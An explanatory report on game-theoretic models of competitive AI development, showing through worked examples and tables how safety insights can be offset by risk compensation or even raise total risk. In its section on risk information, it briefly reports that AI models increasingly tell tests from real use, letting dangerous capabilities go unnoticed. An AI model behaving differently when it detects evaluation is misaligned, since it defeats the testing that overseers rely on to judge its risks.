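# Safety-performance tradeoffs in competitive AI development and the effect of safety insights

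## What the tradeoff, the race and a safety insight are

Companies and states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much effort to put into safety. Chips, engineers and time used to test a system or correct its behaviour can't be used to make it more capable, and the more capable system tends to win the customers or the strategic advantage. Economists and political scientists study this tradeoff with game-theoretic models, many of them adapted from older work on patent races and arms races. The tradeoff also became a public question for the industry in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes one obstacle to slowing down, which is that each firm may expect a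 rival to press ahead if it does.

Reducing how much performance developers must give up for safety might not overcome that obstacle. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, illustrated this with a puzzle in August 2022. Suppose that researchers find a way to align many AI systems, though not all of them, so that they act according to human values with little loss of performance. The researchers tell every relevant company and government. Some years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as they were before the breakthrough. The puzzle is to explain why.

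The puzzle is a thought experiment that introduces the safety-performance tradeoff model, a model of AI competition by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web tool. The puzzle also opens *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Answering the puzzle requires a few terms, most of which have a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech.

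### The tradeoff as a curve

A developer can build and run a system in many ways. Some are wasteful, because another design would be both safer and more capable. Once the developer has discarded those, any further gain in safety reduces performance. The safety-performance tradeoff is the highest safety attainable at each level of performance, which forms a downward-sloping curve on a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Safety means the probability that the system does not cause a disaster. Performance means how capable the system is, and so how likely its developer is to win the competition. Modeling Cooperation compares the curve to the choice between risk and return in the stock market, where an investor who accepts more risk can expect a higher return if things go well.

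*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a military example of the tradeoff. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved performance, because the commanders could respond even if they lost contact with Washington, but Eisenhower knew it also made it more likely that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake. AI developers often face the tradeoff when they divide a budget. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), competitors split their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how they fare against their peers. The performance that a developer gives up for safety is also called a "safety tax".

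A safety insight is a discovery that lets developers build a system with a given level of performance at lower risk. It raises the curve on the graph. The table gives an invented example in which an insight halves the risk at every level of performance.

| Performance | Risk of disaster before the insight | Risk of disaster after the insight |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 10% |
| 80 | 32% | 16% |
| 90 | 44% | 22% |

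Real insights may not raise safety equally at every level of performance. A technique might work well on modest systems but fail on the most capable ones, or it might help only with the most capable ones. How the safety gain varies with performance matters a good deal. So does the performance ceiling, the level beyond which more performance is unattainable or prohibitively expensive.

Lifting the curve is different from moving along it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes better safety technology from a bigger "safety budget", meaning a greater willingness to sacrifice usefulness (here called performance). In the table, a developer that drops from performance 80 to 60 has increased its safety budget but has not discovered anything new about safety.

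The same essay warns that the curve predicts behaviour well if the developer picks the measures that add the most safety per unit of cost, but a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may instead pick whatever satisfies them, which can be expensive, useless or both. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur. That seems right, so conclusions drawn from the curve apply best to developers that understand their own risks and choose their safety measures deliberately.

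### Three kinds of knowledge

Safety research can produce several kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse. A safety insight is knowledge of how to make a system safer. Risk information is knowledge of how dangerous the technology is. Capability information is knowledge of how far along a developer and its rivals are.

The history of nuclear weapons has examples of each. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the oceans. This was risk information, although his calculations later proved flawed, and it was no help in building a safer bomb. American officials also did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb, and this lack of capability information helped push the project forward. The nearest thing to a safety insight came later with permissive action links, which block a warhead until its operator enters a secret code.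 A state that fits them can keep the same warhead with less risk of unauthorized detonation, though the need for a code may slow its use.

A safety insight changes the safety-performance curve a developer faces. Risk information changes only what the developer believes about that curve. For example, a company that thought it was running a 2% risk may learn that the figure is 20%. Capability information changes how much the developer expects to gain from a bit of extra performance, which may be a lot if a rival is equally advanced and very little if the rival is years behind.

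Information about AI risks is scarce. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. AI models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities can go unnoticed before release. A better test would help with this problem but would not by itself make any system safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Modeling AI competition dynamics for better governance* likewise treats the disclosure of secret information about AI risks as a separate research question from the safety-performance tradeoff.

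Even perfect information about risk would not necessarily make developers careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a behavioural study, concludes that safety failures may arise because competition changes the value of taking a risk, not only because people underestimate the risk.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three situations by who knows each developer's capabilities. Capabilities may be public, so that everyone knows every developer's capabilities, or private, so that each developer knows only its own. They may also be unknown even to the developers themselves, because a laboratory can count its chips and researchers without knowing whether these are the things that lead to advanced AI.

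### The race as a game

The leader is the competing developer ahead in capability, and the laggard is the one behind.

Each developer's best choice depends on what the other does, and the standard tool for analysing such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. For example, if everyone at a concert stands, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so everyone keeps standing, although they would all see as well, and more comfortably, if they all sat. An equilibrium can therefore be stable without being good for anybody. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, suggest that AI developers could reach one in practice if each team reduces its safety precautions a little in response to the others, then a little more, until no team can gain by going further.

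AI competitors may face shared risk, which means that a disaster harms those who did not cause it. For example, American and Soviet early-warning systems several times falsely reported a nuclear attack. If either side had believed such a report and fired, both countries would have suffered the war. By contrast, when the American air force moved rapidly from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, but the harm fell mainly on the country that was in a hurry. When risk is shared, a developer that cuts corners on safety also endangers its rivals, and it does not count the danger to them as its own loss. Total risk is the probability of a disaster that harms all developers, given what all of them choose.

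Models that run over time use a hazard as well as a probability. The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) converts a hazard of 1% a month over a year into a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. Developers in such models choose how fast to go. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding development to the speed at which safety advances.

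How hard developers compete depends on how much they mind losing. Enmity, written *e*, measures how much worse a developer considers a rival's safe victory than its own. It ranges from 0, where the developer does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. Stafford and colleagues give the example that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would hardly sacrifice safety to get there first, but Russia might.

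The outcome of a race also depends on its decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If developers can reach advanced AI by running known methods on more computing power, the one with more computing power will probably win, and the race is decisive. If success depends instead on finding an algorithm that nobody has thought of, a developer that is slightly behind may well find it first. In Emery and colleagues' formula for two developers, the one with a performance lead of *d* has a 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)) chance of winning, where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each developer has a 50% chance whatever the lead. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's chance is about 52% at *m* = 1 and 73% at *m* = 10, and it approaches certainty as *m* grows.

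To calculate anything, one has to put numbers on the outcomes. The convention here follows Armstrong and colleagues:

- Winning safely is worth 1.
- Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − *e*.
- A disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it.

Stafford and colleagues use 0, −*e* and −1 for the same outcomes, which shifts the scale down by one and changes no decision. Both versions assume that losing is never worse than disaster, which excludes developers who would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's win. The numbers also cover only what the developers stand to lose, not what the public does, so a level of risk that suits every developer may still be far too high for everyone else.

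In the simplest case, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. A developer's expected payoff is then its chance of winning times its own safety, plus its rival's chance of winning times the rival's safety times (1 − *e*).

If two equally matched developers each have a safety of 90% and enmity is 0.5, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. Suppose one cuts its safety to 80%, and the extra performance raises its chance of winning to 70%. Its expected value rises to 0.695, so it gains from the cut. Its rival's falls to 0.55, but the rival can raise it to 0.6 by making the same cut. If these are the only two safety levels available, neither developer can then gain by returning to 90% on its own. Both are worse off than at the start, and total risk has doubled from 10% to 20%.

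These figures are invented, and small changes to them give a different answer. If decisiveness were lower, so that cutting safety raised the chance of winning only to 55%, the developer that made the cut would have an expected payoff of about 0.64 and would do better to leave its safety alone. The cut would also be a mistake with the original odds and enmity at 0.2 (0.776 against 0.81). But if both developers had already cut their safety in that second case, neither would gain by reversing the cut alone (0.718 against 0.72). A game can have more than one equilibrium, and which one the players reach may depend on what they expect of each other.

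### Direct effect and risk compensation

Stafford and colleagues distinguish two effects of a safety insight in this game. The direct effect is the fall in risk at unchanged performance. In the table above, the risk for a developer at performance 60 falls from 20% to 10%. The second effect is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The insight makes higher performance less dangerous than it was, so the developer may decide to increase performance.

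Seatbelts and bicycle helmets are the usual examples of risk compensation, and Modeling Cooperation notes that in most such cases people offset some of the safety benefit by taking more risk, but not all of it. Unlike drivers, AI developers compete with each other, so when one moves to a more capable system, the others come under pressure to follow. Harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation can make new technologies prone to serious risk compensation even without competition, but competition often makes it worse.

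A sensible developer can know the risks exactly, before and after the insight, and still choose to use the improvement to increase performance. Risk compensation therefore differs from complacency, in which people believe they are safer than they are.

Risk compensation also differs from moral hazard, though the two are often confused. Stafford and colleagues say that risk compensation begins when an action becomes less likely to cause harm, and moral hazard begins when the harm moves from the person who decides to someone else. Braking later because the car has better brakes is risk compensation, while leaving it unlocked because the insurer will pay for a theft is moral hazard. For an AI developer, a better alignment technique could prompt risk compensation, and a law that capped its liability for accidents could create moral hazard. (Emery and colleagues use "moral hazard" to mean the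 temptation to rely on other developers' safety efforts instead of making one's own.) Making developers pay for the damage they cause is a natural remedy for moral hazard, but a developer that already bore the full cost of a disaster could still respond to a safety insight by taking more risk.

The change in total risk is the sum of the direct effect and risk compensation. Suppose that every developer in the table starts at performance 60, with a risk of 20%. If they all stay there after the insight, risk falls to 10%. If they all move up to 80, risk falls only to 16%. If they all move up to 90, risk rises to 22%, higher than before the insight. Modeling Cooperation's puzzle describes a case between the last two, where the two effects cancel exactly. The central question about safety insights in a race is under what conditions the sum is negative or positive.

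## How a safety insight changes equilibrium risk in a contest model

How much risk compensation reduces the benefit of a safety insight depends on what developers can win by taking more risk. In a contest model, each developer's chance of winning rises with its own performance and falls with its rivals', and a developer that is slightly ahead can still lose. Trager and colleagues designed the safety-performance tradeoff model to work out how an insight changes total risk in such a competition.

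### The safety-performance tradeoff model

The working paper behind the model, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, dates from August 2022. Jensen and colleagues cite what looks like an earlier version, *Strategic Implications of AI Safety Research*, from February 2021. Neither seems to be public, so this account relies on the authors' description, which Modeling Cooperation published with the web app. The description explains the model in words and graphs, without equations.

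Competing developers each pick a point on the safety-performance curve, which ends at the performance ceiling. A safety insight then raises the curve for everyone, and the developers choose again. Users of the web app can set the parameters for two scenarios and compare the results on a graph.

The outcome depends on how far below the ceiling the developers started. If they were well below it, the insight lets them move to more capable systems at a risk they already found acceptable, and each has a reason to do so before its rivals do. Competition can then erode the whole benefit, which is how the model explains a wasted alignment breakthrough.

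If the developers are already at the performance ceiling, they can't raise performance, so the insight reduces risk by its full direct effect. A series of insights can therefore leave total risk unchanged at first and start to reduce it only once safety has become so easy to achieve that the developers reach the ceiling.

Modeling Cooperation draws a surprising conclusion from this. Small safety insights may be most useful when developers care little about safety, because such developers probably operate at the ceiling already. Developers that care somewhat about safety hold back, and a small insight gives them a reason to hold back less. With them, only the largest insights are sure to reduce risk. (Careless developers are still the more dangerous ones to begin with. The claim is about how much a given insight changes their risk.)

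### A worked example

A small example, constructed for this text, shows how competition can exactly cancel the benefit of a safety insight. The paper's equations may well look different.

Two identical developers each choose a level of performance *p*. The risk that a developer's system would cause a disaster is *r* = *p*/θ, where θ (theta) is the amount of safety knowledge, which both developers share. A system with performance 0.5 has a 25% risk at θ = 2 and a 12.5% risk at θ = 4. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster. As before, a developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

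In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with a performance of 0.6 beats a rival with 0.4 in 60% of cases. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. This one is the simplest of a family that goes back to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of the AI race, also draws on Tullock for its leading example.

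Suppose that both developers have the same performance and one of them considers adding 1%.

- Its chance of winning rises by a quarter of a percentage point, from 50% to 50.25%. Where the systems turn out safe, this replaces a rival's victory with its own, an improvement worth *e*. The gain is therefore 0.0025 × *e* × (1 − *r*).
- Its own risk also rises by 1%, from *r* to 1.01*r*. This matters only in the half of cases in which it wins, so the loss is 0.005 × *r*.

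If the gain is larger, both developers add performance. If the loss is larger, both cut back. They stop where the two are equal, which gives *e*(1 − *r*) = 2*r*, or

*r* = *e* / (2 + *e*).

This formula doesn't include safety knowledge, θ, so the equilibrium risk is 33% with *e* = 1 and 20% with *e* = 0.5 at any level of θ. An extra 1% of performance always has the same effect on the odds of winning and the same proportional effect on risk. If θ doubles, both developers therefore double their performance, and their risk and even chances of winning stay the same.

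They also end up no better off. Each developer's expected payoff in equilibrium is (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2), which is a third when *e* = 1, before and after the insight. If they could agree to keep their systems harmless, each could expect a half. (Economists have studied this question outside AI as well. Hoy and Polborn (2015), in *The value of technology improvements in games with externalities*, derived conditions under which better safety technology makes players better or worse off in equilibrium, when each player's payoff depends on its own precautions and on the average precautions of the others.)

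A performance ceiling changes the result. Suppose that no developer can go above *p* = 1.

| Safety knowledge θ | Performance, *e* = 1 | Total risk, *e* = 1 | Performance, *e* = 0.5 | Total risk, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.40 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.60 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 20% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 17% | 1.00 | 17% |

With *e* = 1, the developers use the first improvement, from θ = 2 to θ = 3, entirely to increase performance. They then reach the ceiling, and every later insight goes entirely toward reducing risk. With *e* = 0.5, the developers have less to gain from winning, so they start lower on the curve and don't reach the ceiling until θ = 5. Total risk falls only beyond that point.

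The row for θ = 4 illustrates Modeling Cooperation's conclusion. An insight that raises θ from 4 to 5 cuts the hostile pair's risk from 25% to 20% but leaves the milder pair's at 20%. The hostile pair's risk is at least as high as the milder pair's throughout the table.

In general, the developers reach the ceiling when θ = (2 + *e*)/*e*. At *e* = 0.2, this threshold is θ = 11, so safety knowledge would have to increase more than fivefold from θ = 2 before it lowered total risk. Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern in a longer game, in which two states learn about a technology over time and decide each period whether to deploy it. In that game, further safety improvements reliably reduce risk only once both states already deploy the most powerful version they can, which happens at a lower level of safety when enmity is high.

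### Insights that make some performance free

The cancellation depends on how the insight's effect on risk varies with performance. A rise in θ reduces risk by the same proportion at every level of performance, as a monitoring system might if it caught half of all dangerous actions regardless of how capable the monitored system was. Another insight might make systems with modest performance completely safe without changing how much risk further performance adds.

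To represent this second sort, let a fixed amount *f* of performance become free of risk. The risk of a more capable system is then *r* = (*p* − *f*)/θ. The same balance of gain and loss as before gives

*r* = (*e* − 2*f*/θ) / (2 + *e*),

as long as this is positive and the developers remain below the ceiling.

With *e* = 1 and θ = 2, both developers choose performance 0.67 before the insight and run a 33% risk. The insight then lets them reach performance 0.5 without risk. If they stayed at 0.67, their risk would fall to 8%, but in equilibrium they raise performance to 0.83 and their risk falls only to 17%. Risk compensation offsets a third of the possible reduction, or 8 of 25 percentage points.

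The fraction lost is *e*/(2 + *e*) for any insight of this kind, so it is only a fifth when *e* = 0.5. An insight large enough that *f* reaches *e*θ/2 removes the risk altogether. The developers then stop at the highest performance they can reach without risk, because going any further would hurt them more through added danger than it would help them through better odds of winning.

Both cases follow from one rule. If η (eta) is the percentage by which risk rises when performance rises by 1%, the loss from raising performance by 1% is 0.005 × η × *r*, and the equilibrium risk is *r* = *e*/(2η + *e*). When risk is proportional to performance, η is always 1, whatever the value of θ. After the insight that makes the first 0.5 of performance risk-free, η is 2.5 at the new equilibrium, so risk falls to 17%.

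In this contest, a safety insight's effect on total risk depends more on how it changes the relative danger of the next step than on how it changes the level of danger. Total risk falls if the insight makes the next step a proportionally bigger increase in risk than it was, and can rise if the insight makes that increase proportionally smaller. A different rule for picking the winner can also make total risk rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers that outcome highly unlikely in practice.

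It isn't obvious whether real alignment techniques act more like free performance or a rise in θ. The breakthrough in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle works for many systems but not all, which sounds more like free performance. Under the example's assumptions, developers would lose only part of the benefit, unless the ceiling was so far away that the techniques covered just a small fraction of the performance developers wanted.

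### When the most reckless developer endangers everyone

In the worked example, a reckless developer that loses the race does no harm. This assumption suits a competition that ends with the first success, but AI companies mostly release their systems side by side. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies a contest in which every developer has a system in use and any of these systems can cause the catastrophe.

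Two or more developers each decide how tightly to restrict their technology, for example by limiting how much an AI system may do on its own. Tighter restrictions make the technology safer but less competitive. If any developer's technology reaches a critical level of freedom, it causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone's prospects. Nobody knows what that level is, only how likely it is to be below any given point. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the least restricted system.

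In Polborn's model, all developers choose the same level of restrictions, even if some care about winning much more than others. A developer with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival can loosen them a little and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger, because the rival's system already determines the danger. It therefore keeps loosening its restrictions until they match the rival's. The developer with the strongest desire to win then determines how loose the shared restrictions can get, since it is the first to find further loosening worthwhile.

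The same reasoning has a bleak implication. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, a single developer that keeps its own only hurts its chances and protects nobody, so total recklessness is always an equilibrium. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, on the argument that players would naturally coordinate on it. (The worked example has only one equilibrium below the ceiling, so the issue doesn't come up there.)

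Polborn considers a case where the probability of catastrophe rises linearly as developers loosen their restrictions. The slope does not affect the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium, provided that developers still have some restrictions left. An insight that halved the danger at every level of freedom would lead developers to allow their systems twice as much freedom, which cancels the safety gain as in the worked example. Once developers have no restrictions left to remove, further insights have their full effect in reducing risk, as they do at the performance ceiling.

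Risk can be high even if no developer cares much about winning. Suppose the keener of two developers to win prefers victory to defeat only a tenth as strongly as it prefers defeat to catastrophe, which is an enmity of about 0.09 on the scale used here. If the decisiveness of the contest is 3, a developer with 1% more performance than its rival wins just under 51% of the time, and Polborn's formula gives a 7% probability of catastrophe. If the decisiveness is 30, the same lead wins 57% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is 42%.

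The two models differ on how the number of developers affects risk. In Polborn's, risk is highest with two developers, as long as winning rather than losing doesn't matter more to the keenest developer than avoiding catastrophe. Risk falls from 42% with two developers to 32% with five. In the worked example, adding developers raises risk. With *e* = 1, it rises from 33% with two developers to 40% with three and 44% with five.

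The result depends on who can cause the disaster. When only the winner can, a developer's own recklessness matters to it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as the field grows. When the most reckless system endangers everyone regardless of who wins, a developer's recklessness can hurt it even if it loses, while the extra chance of winning from taking slightly more risk still shrinks with each new competitor. Gan also finds that adding laboratories raises total risk in his calibrated cases, although in his model a catastrophe can start at any of them. The effect of the number of developers is therefore sensitive to such details, but a proportional insight cancels out in both simple contests.

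### How much depends on the other assumptions

In the worked example, performance is valuable only for winning, so a developer without a rival would choose a system with almost no performance and almost no risk. That isn't realistic. If the value of a safe victory instead grows with the square root of the winning system's performance, and *e* is still 1, a lone developer would accept a risk of 33% and two competing developers would accept 50%. Doubling θ changes neither figure. Competition therefore raises risk, but risk compensation is complete even without a rival.

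The insight does bring a benefit in this version, because the same risk now yields a more capable system. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who enjoys the capability and who bears the risk. The prize may also have diminishing returns to performance. Redwood Research points out that in this case, progress in capabilities can increase a developer's safety budget, since the developer has less use for additional performance and gives some up more readily.

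The assumption that the ceiling is fixed matters more for the policy conclusion. In the worked example with *e* = 1, raising θ from 3 to 6 cuts risk from 33% to 17% if the ceiling stays at 1. If the ceiling rises to 1.5, risk falls only to 25%, and if it rises to 2, risk doesn't fall at all. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that its model leaves out one way the ceiling could rise, which is that a safety improvement may encourage researchers to develop technologies that raise it. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though probably less than among developers far below the ceiling.

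In AI, the performance ceiling would probably rise without help from safety research. Gan, for instance, assumes that the computing power available to developers doubles every six months. An insight's full benefit at the ceiling is therefore best understood as a short-run result. The insight reduces the risk of the systems developers can build this year, and how long the reduction lasts depends on whether safety knowledge keeps growing at least as fast as achievable performance.

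In the worked example, developers can also raise performance up to the ceiling with no drawback except the added danger. In Jensen and colleagues' model, they have to buy more computing power to do so. Jensen and colleagues built the model to study changes in the price of computing power, not safety insights, but one can use its equations to calculate the effect of making safety spending twice as productive.

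In an example with two identical developers, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the initial risk is 20%. Performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. The odds of a safe outcome grow with the square root of safety spending and fall in proportion to performance. If there is a disaster, the developers lose nothing beyond the prize. With spending unchanged, the insight would cut the risk to 11%. In equilibrium, the developers spend about a quarter less on safety and somewhat over a quarter more on performance, so the risk falls only to 14%.

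The insight therefore keeps about two thirds of its effect. Doubling performance takes four times the computing power under these assumptions, so the expense slows developers well before they reach any fixed limit. Complete erosion of the insight's effect looks like a special case that requires performance to be cheap to increase and risk to grow in proportion to performance.

Differences between the developers have a fairly small effect on risk. If one developer has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.5, the first chooses a risk of 30% and the second 23%. Total risk is 27%, which is between the totals for two developers with enmity 1 and two with enmity 0.5. In Polborn's model, by contrast, the keener developer would set the level of risk for both. Doubling θ still doesn't change the risk, because both developers scale up together and their odds of winning stay the same.

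However, the hostile developer reaches the ceiling when θ is about 3.3, and the milder one when θ is 5. Between those values, an insight restrains only the hostile developer. At θ = 4, total risk has fallen to about 23%, while the milder developer is still using each improvement to raise its performance. All this assumes that both developers have the same insight. If only one had it, that would also change who is likely to win.

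The developers in these examples choose only once. In reality, safety knowledge accumulates as capabilities advance, and Gan's model includes this accumulation. Three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during a takeoff period, in which AI systems progress from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Meanwhile, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later stage. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

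Gan then varies the safety yield, the amount of knowledge a month of safety research produces. Raising it is close to a proportional safety insight. The table gives the probability of catastrophe over the whole takeoff period, first at the original speed and then at the speed the laboratories choose once they know about the higher yield.

| Safety yield, compared with baseline | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Risk at the original speed | Risk at the speed the laboratories choose |
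|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 32% | 44% |

Faster development offsets between a quarter and a third of the gain. The laboratories keep the rest partly because speed has a drawback here that performance doesn't have in the one-shot contest. A laboratory that hurries reaches the dangerous stages with less safety knowledge, and a higher yield makes each month of waiting more productive. The last row also reflects a limit on speed. Safety research takes a fixed 5% of computing power, so a laboratory can devote at most 95% to capability research.

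These percentages illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose a 50% research share in the baseline. The differences between columns are more informative than the level of risk in any one column. Even with the doubled yield, the risk is far above the 6% that Gan calculates for a common rule on speed at the baseline yield.

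All of these models assume that the more capable system tends to win and that safety by itself attracts no customers. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a possible exception, since few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which a provider and the firms that depend on it all invest in safety. The firms invest more when they compete on safety. When the provider invests more, the firms invest less, which is also risk compensation, but the reduction is too small to cancel the provider's increase.

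The better assumption depends on the harm. Buyers can notice an unreliable product and switch to a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. It adds that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. A disaster that strikes customers and non-customers alike is an extreme case of harm to third parties, because nobody can avoid it by buying from a safer company. The contest is probably the better model for that kind of risk.

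## Models in which a safety insight raises total risk

In most of the contest examples above, developers can raise performance in steps as small as they like, and risk compensation at worst cancels the benefit of a safety insight. Many real decisions involve only a few distinct options. A company releases a system or holds it back, and an army either lets a machine fire without human approval or doesn't. In such cases, an insight can make a dangerous option just attractive enough that all developers switch to it, which raises total risk.

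### Two developers, two versions

An example constructed for this text shows how this happens. Two developers each deploy either a modest system, which carries no risk, or a powerful one, which causes a disaster with probability *d*, independently for each developer. A powerful system always beats a modest one, and two systems of the same kind are equally likely to win. As before, payoffs run from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a safe victory.

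With *e* = 0.5, a developer can expect the following payoffs before and after an insight that cuts *d* from 0.4 to 0.2.

| Own system | Rival's system | Payoff at *d* = 0.4 | Payoff at *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Modest | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Powerful | Modest | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Modest | Powerful | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Powerful | Powerful | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Before the insight, a developer whose rival builds a modest system gets 0.75 from a modest system and 0.60 from a powerful one. If the rival builds a powerful system, those figures are 0.30 and 0.27. The modest system is better either way, so both developers choose it and total risk is zero.

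After the insight, each developer does better with the powerful system whether the other deploys a modest system (0.80 against 0.75) or a powerful one (0.48 against 0.40), so both deploy it. They avoid disaster only if both systems are safe, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Total risk therefore rises from zero to 36%, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.48. Both would be better off if they both returned to modest systems, but a developer that did so alone would get only 0.40.

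The same insight reduces total risk if the developers are more hostile. With *e* = 0.9, two modest developers would get 0.55 each, and either could get 0.60 by switching to the powerful system at *d* = 0.4. Once both have switched, they get 0.20 each, and one that went back to the modest system would get 0.06. Both therefore deploy powerful systems before the insight, and total risk is 64%. Cutting *d* to 0.2 doesn't change their choices. Switching to the powerful system when both are modest now yields 0.80 instead of 0.55, and switching back when both are powerful yields 0.08 instead of 0.35. Total risk falls to 36% because the powerful systems are safer and both developers were already deploying them.

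In general, two developers can sustain mutual restraint if *d* is at least *e*/2. The next table shows total risk in the safest equilibrium at several values of *d*.

| Risk of a powerful system, *d* | Total risk, *e* = 0.5 | Total risk, *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 10% |

A safety insight can also raise total risk when developers are hostile. If they are restraining themselves at *d* = 0.5, an insight that lowers *d* to 0.4 ends their restraint and raises total risk from zero to 64%. Their restraint ends earlier than the milder pair's, while the technology is still very unsafe. The milder pair's restraint ends at *d* = 0.25, where total risk jumps to about 44%, and only a perfectly safe powerful system would bring their risk back to zero.

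For some values of *d*, including 0.3 for the milder pair, mutual recklessness and mutual restraint are both equilibria. Developers already in the reckless equilibrium would gain from any insight. The example also treats winning as the only benefit of a powerful system, so it may exaggerate how much the developers lose by switching. The insight would still raise total risk in the safest equilibrium from zero to 20% even if only the winner's system could cause a disaster.

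### Deploying now or waiting

Safety improvements can also raise total risk in the longer game by Stafford and colleagues, where states may wait until they understand the technology better. The paper is a November 2022 draft labeled "preliminary" and doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal.

Two states compete to be the first to gain a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about it. In every period, both states see each other's level, and then each chooses either to wait or to deploy any version up to its own level. At the end of the period, each state that hasn't reached the top level has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

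Deployment can bring victory, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail harmlessly, in which case the game continues. More capable versions fail less often. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version acts first, and the other acts only if that attempt fails harmlessly.

The risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys. Full deployment means using the most powerful version the state can build, which it has had little time to test. Partial deployment means using a version one level below, which is safer but less likely to win. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

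Waiting to deploy makes a state's victory safer, but its rival may deploy first and might then win or cause a disaster that ruins both. A state may even deploy early to end the race before a reckless rival can deploy.

A safety improvement in this game lowers the risk of full deployment. If the states don't change their behaviour, overall risk falls or stays the same. But the improvement may also lead a state that was waiting, or using a safer version, to deploy fully.

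In one of the paper's illustrations, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. Partial deployment has a 5% risk, and each state has a 25% chance of learning enough to move up in each period. The states behave in one of three ways, depending on the risk of full deployment:

- Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up before the leader has mastered the technology, both deploy partially.
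- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys partially at once and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy fully.
- Below about 17%, each state always deploys the most powerful version it can.

At the 20% threshold, the leader stops waiting, although partial deployment is no safer than before, because two tied states would now deploy fully. The leader therefore expects a worse outcome if the laggard catches up, and has more reason to try to win before then. A safety improvement to one version can thus affect behaviour at a stage of the race where nobody uses that version.

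The next table shows the probability that the race ends in disaster, calculated for this report from the paper's rules and the values in its illustrations. In the right-hand column, enmity is higher, at 0.6, and everything else is the same.

| Risk of full deployment | Overall risk, *e* = 0.3 | Overall risk, *e* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
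| 6% | 6% | 6% |

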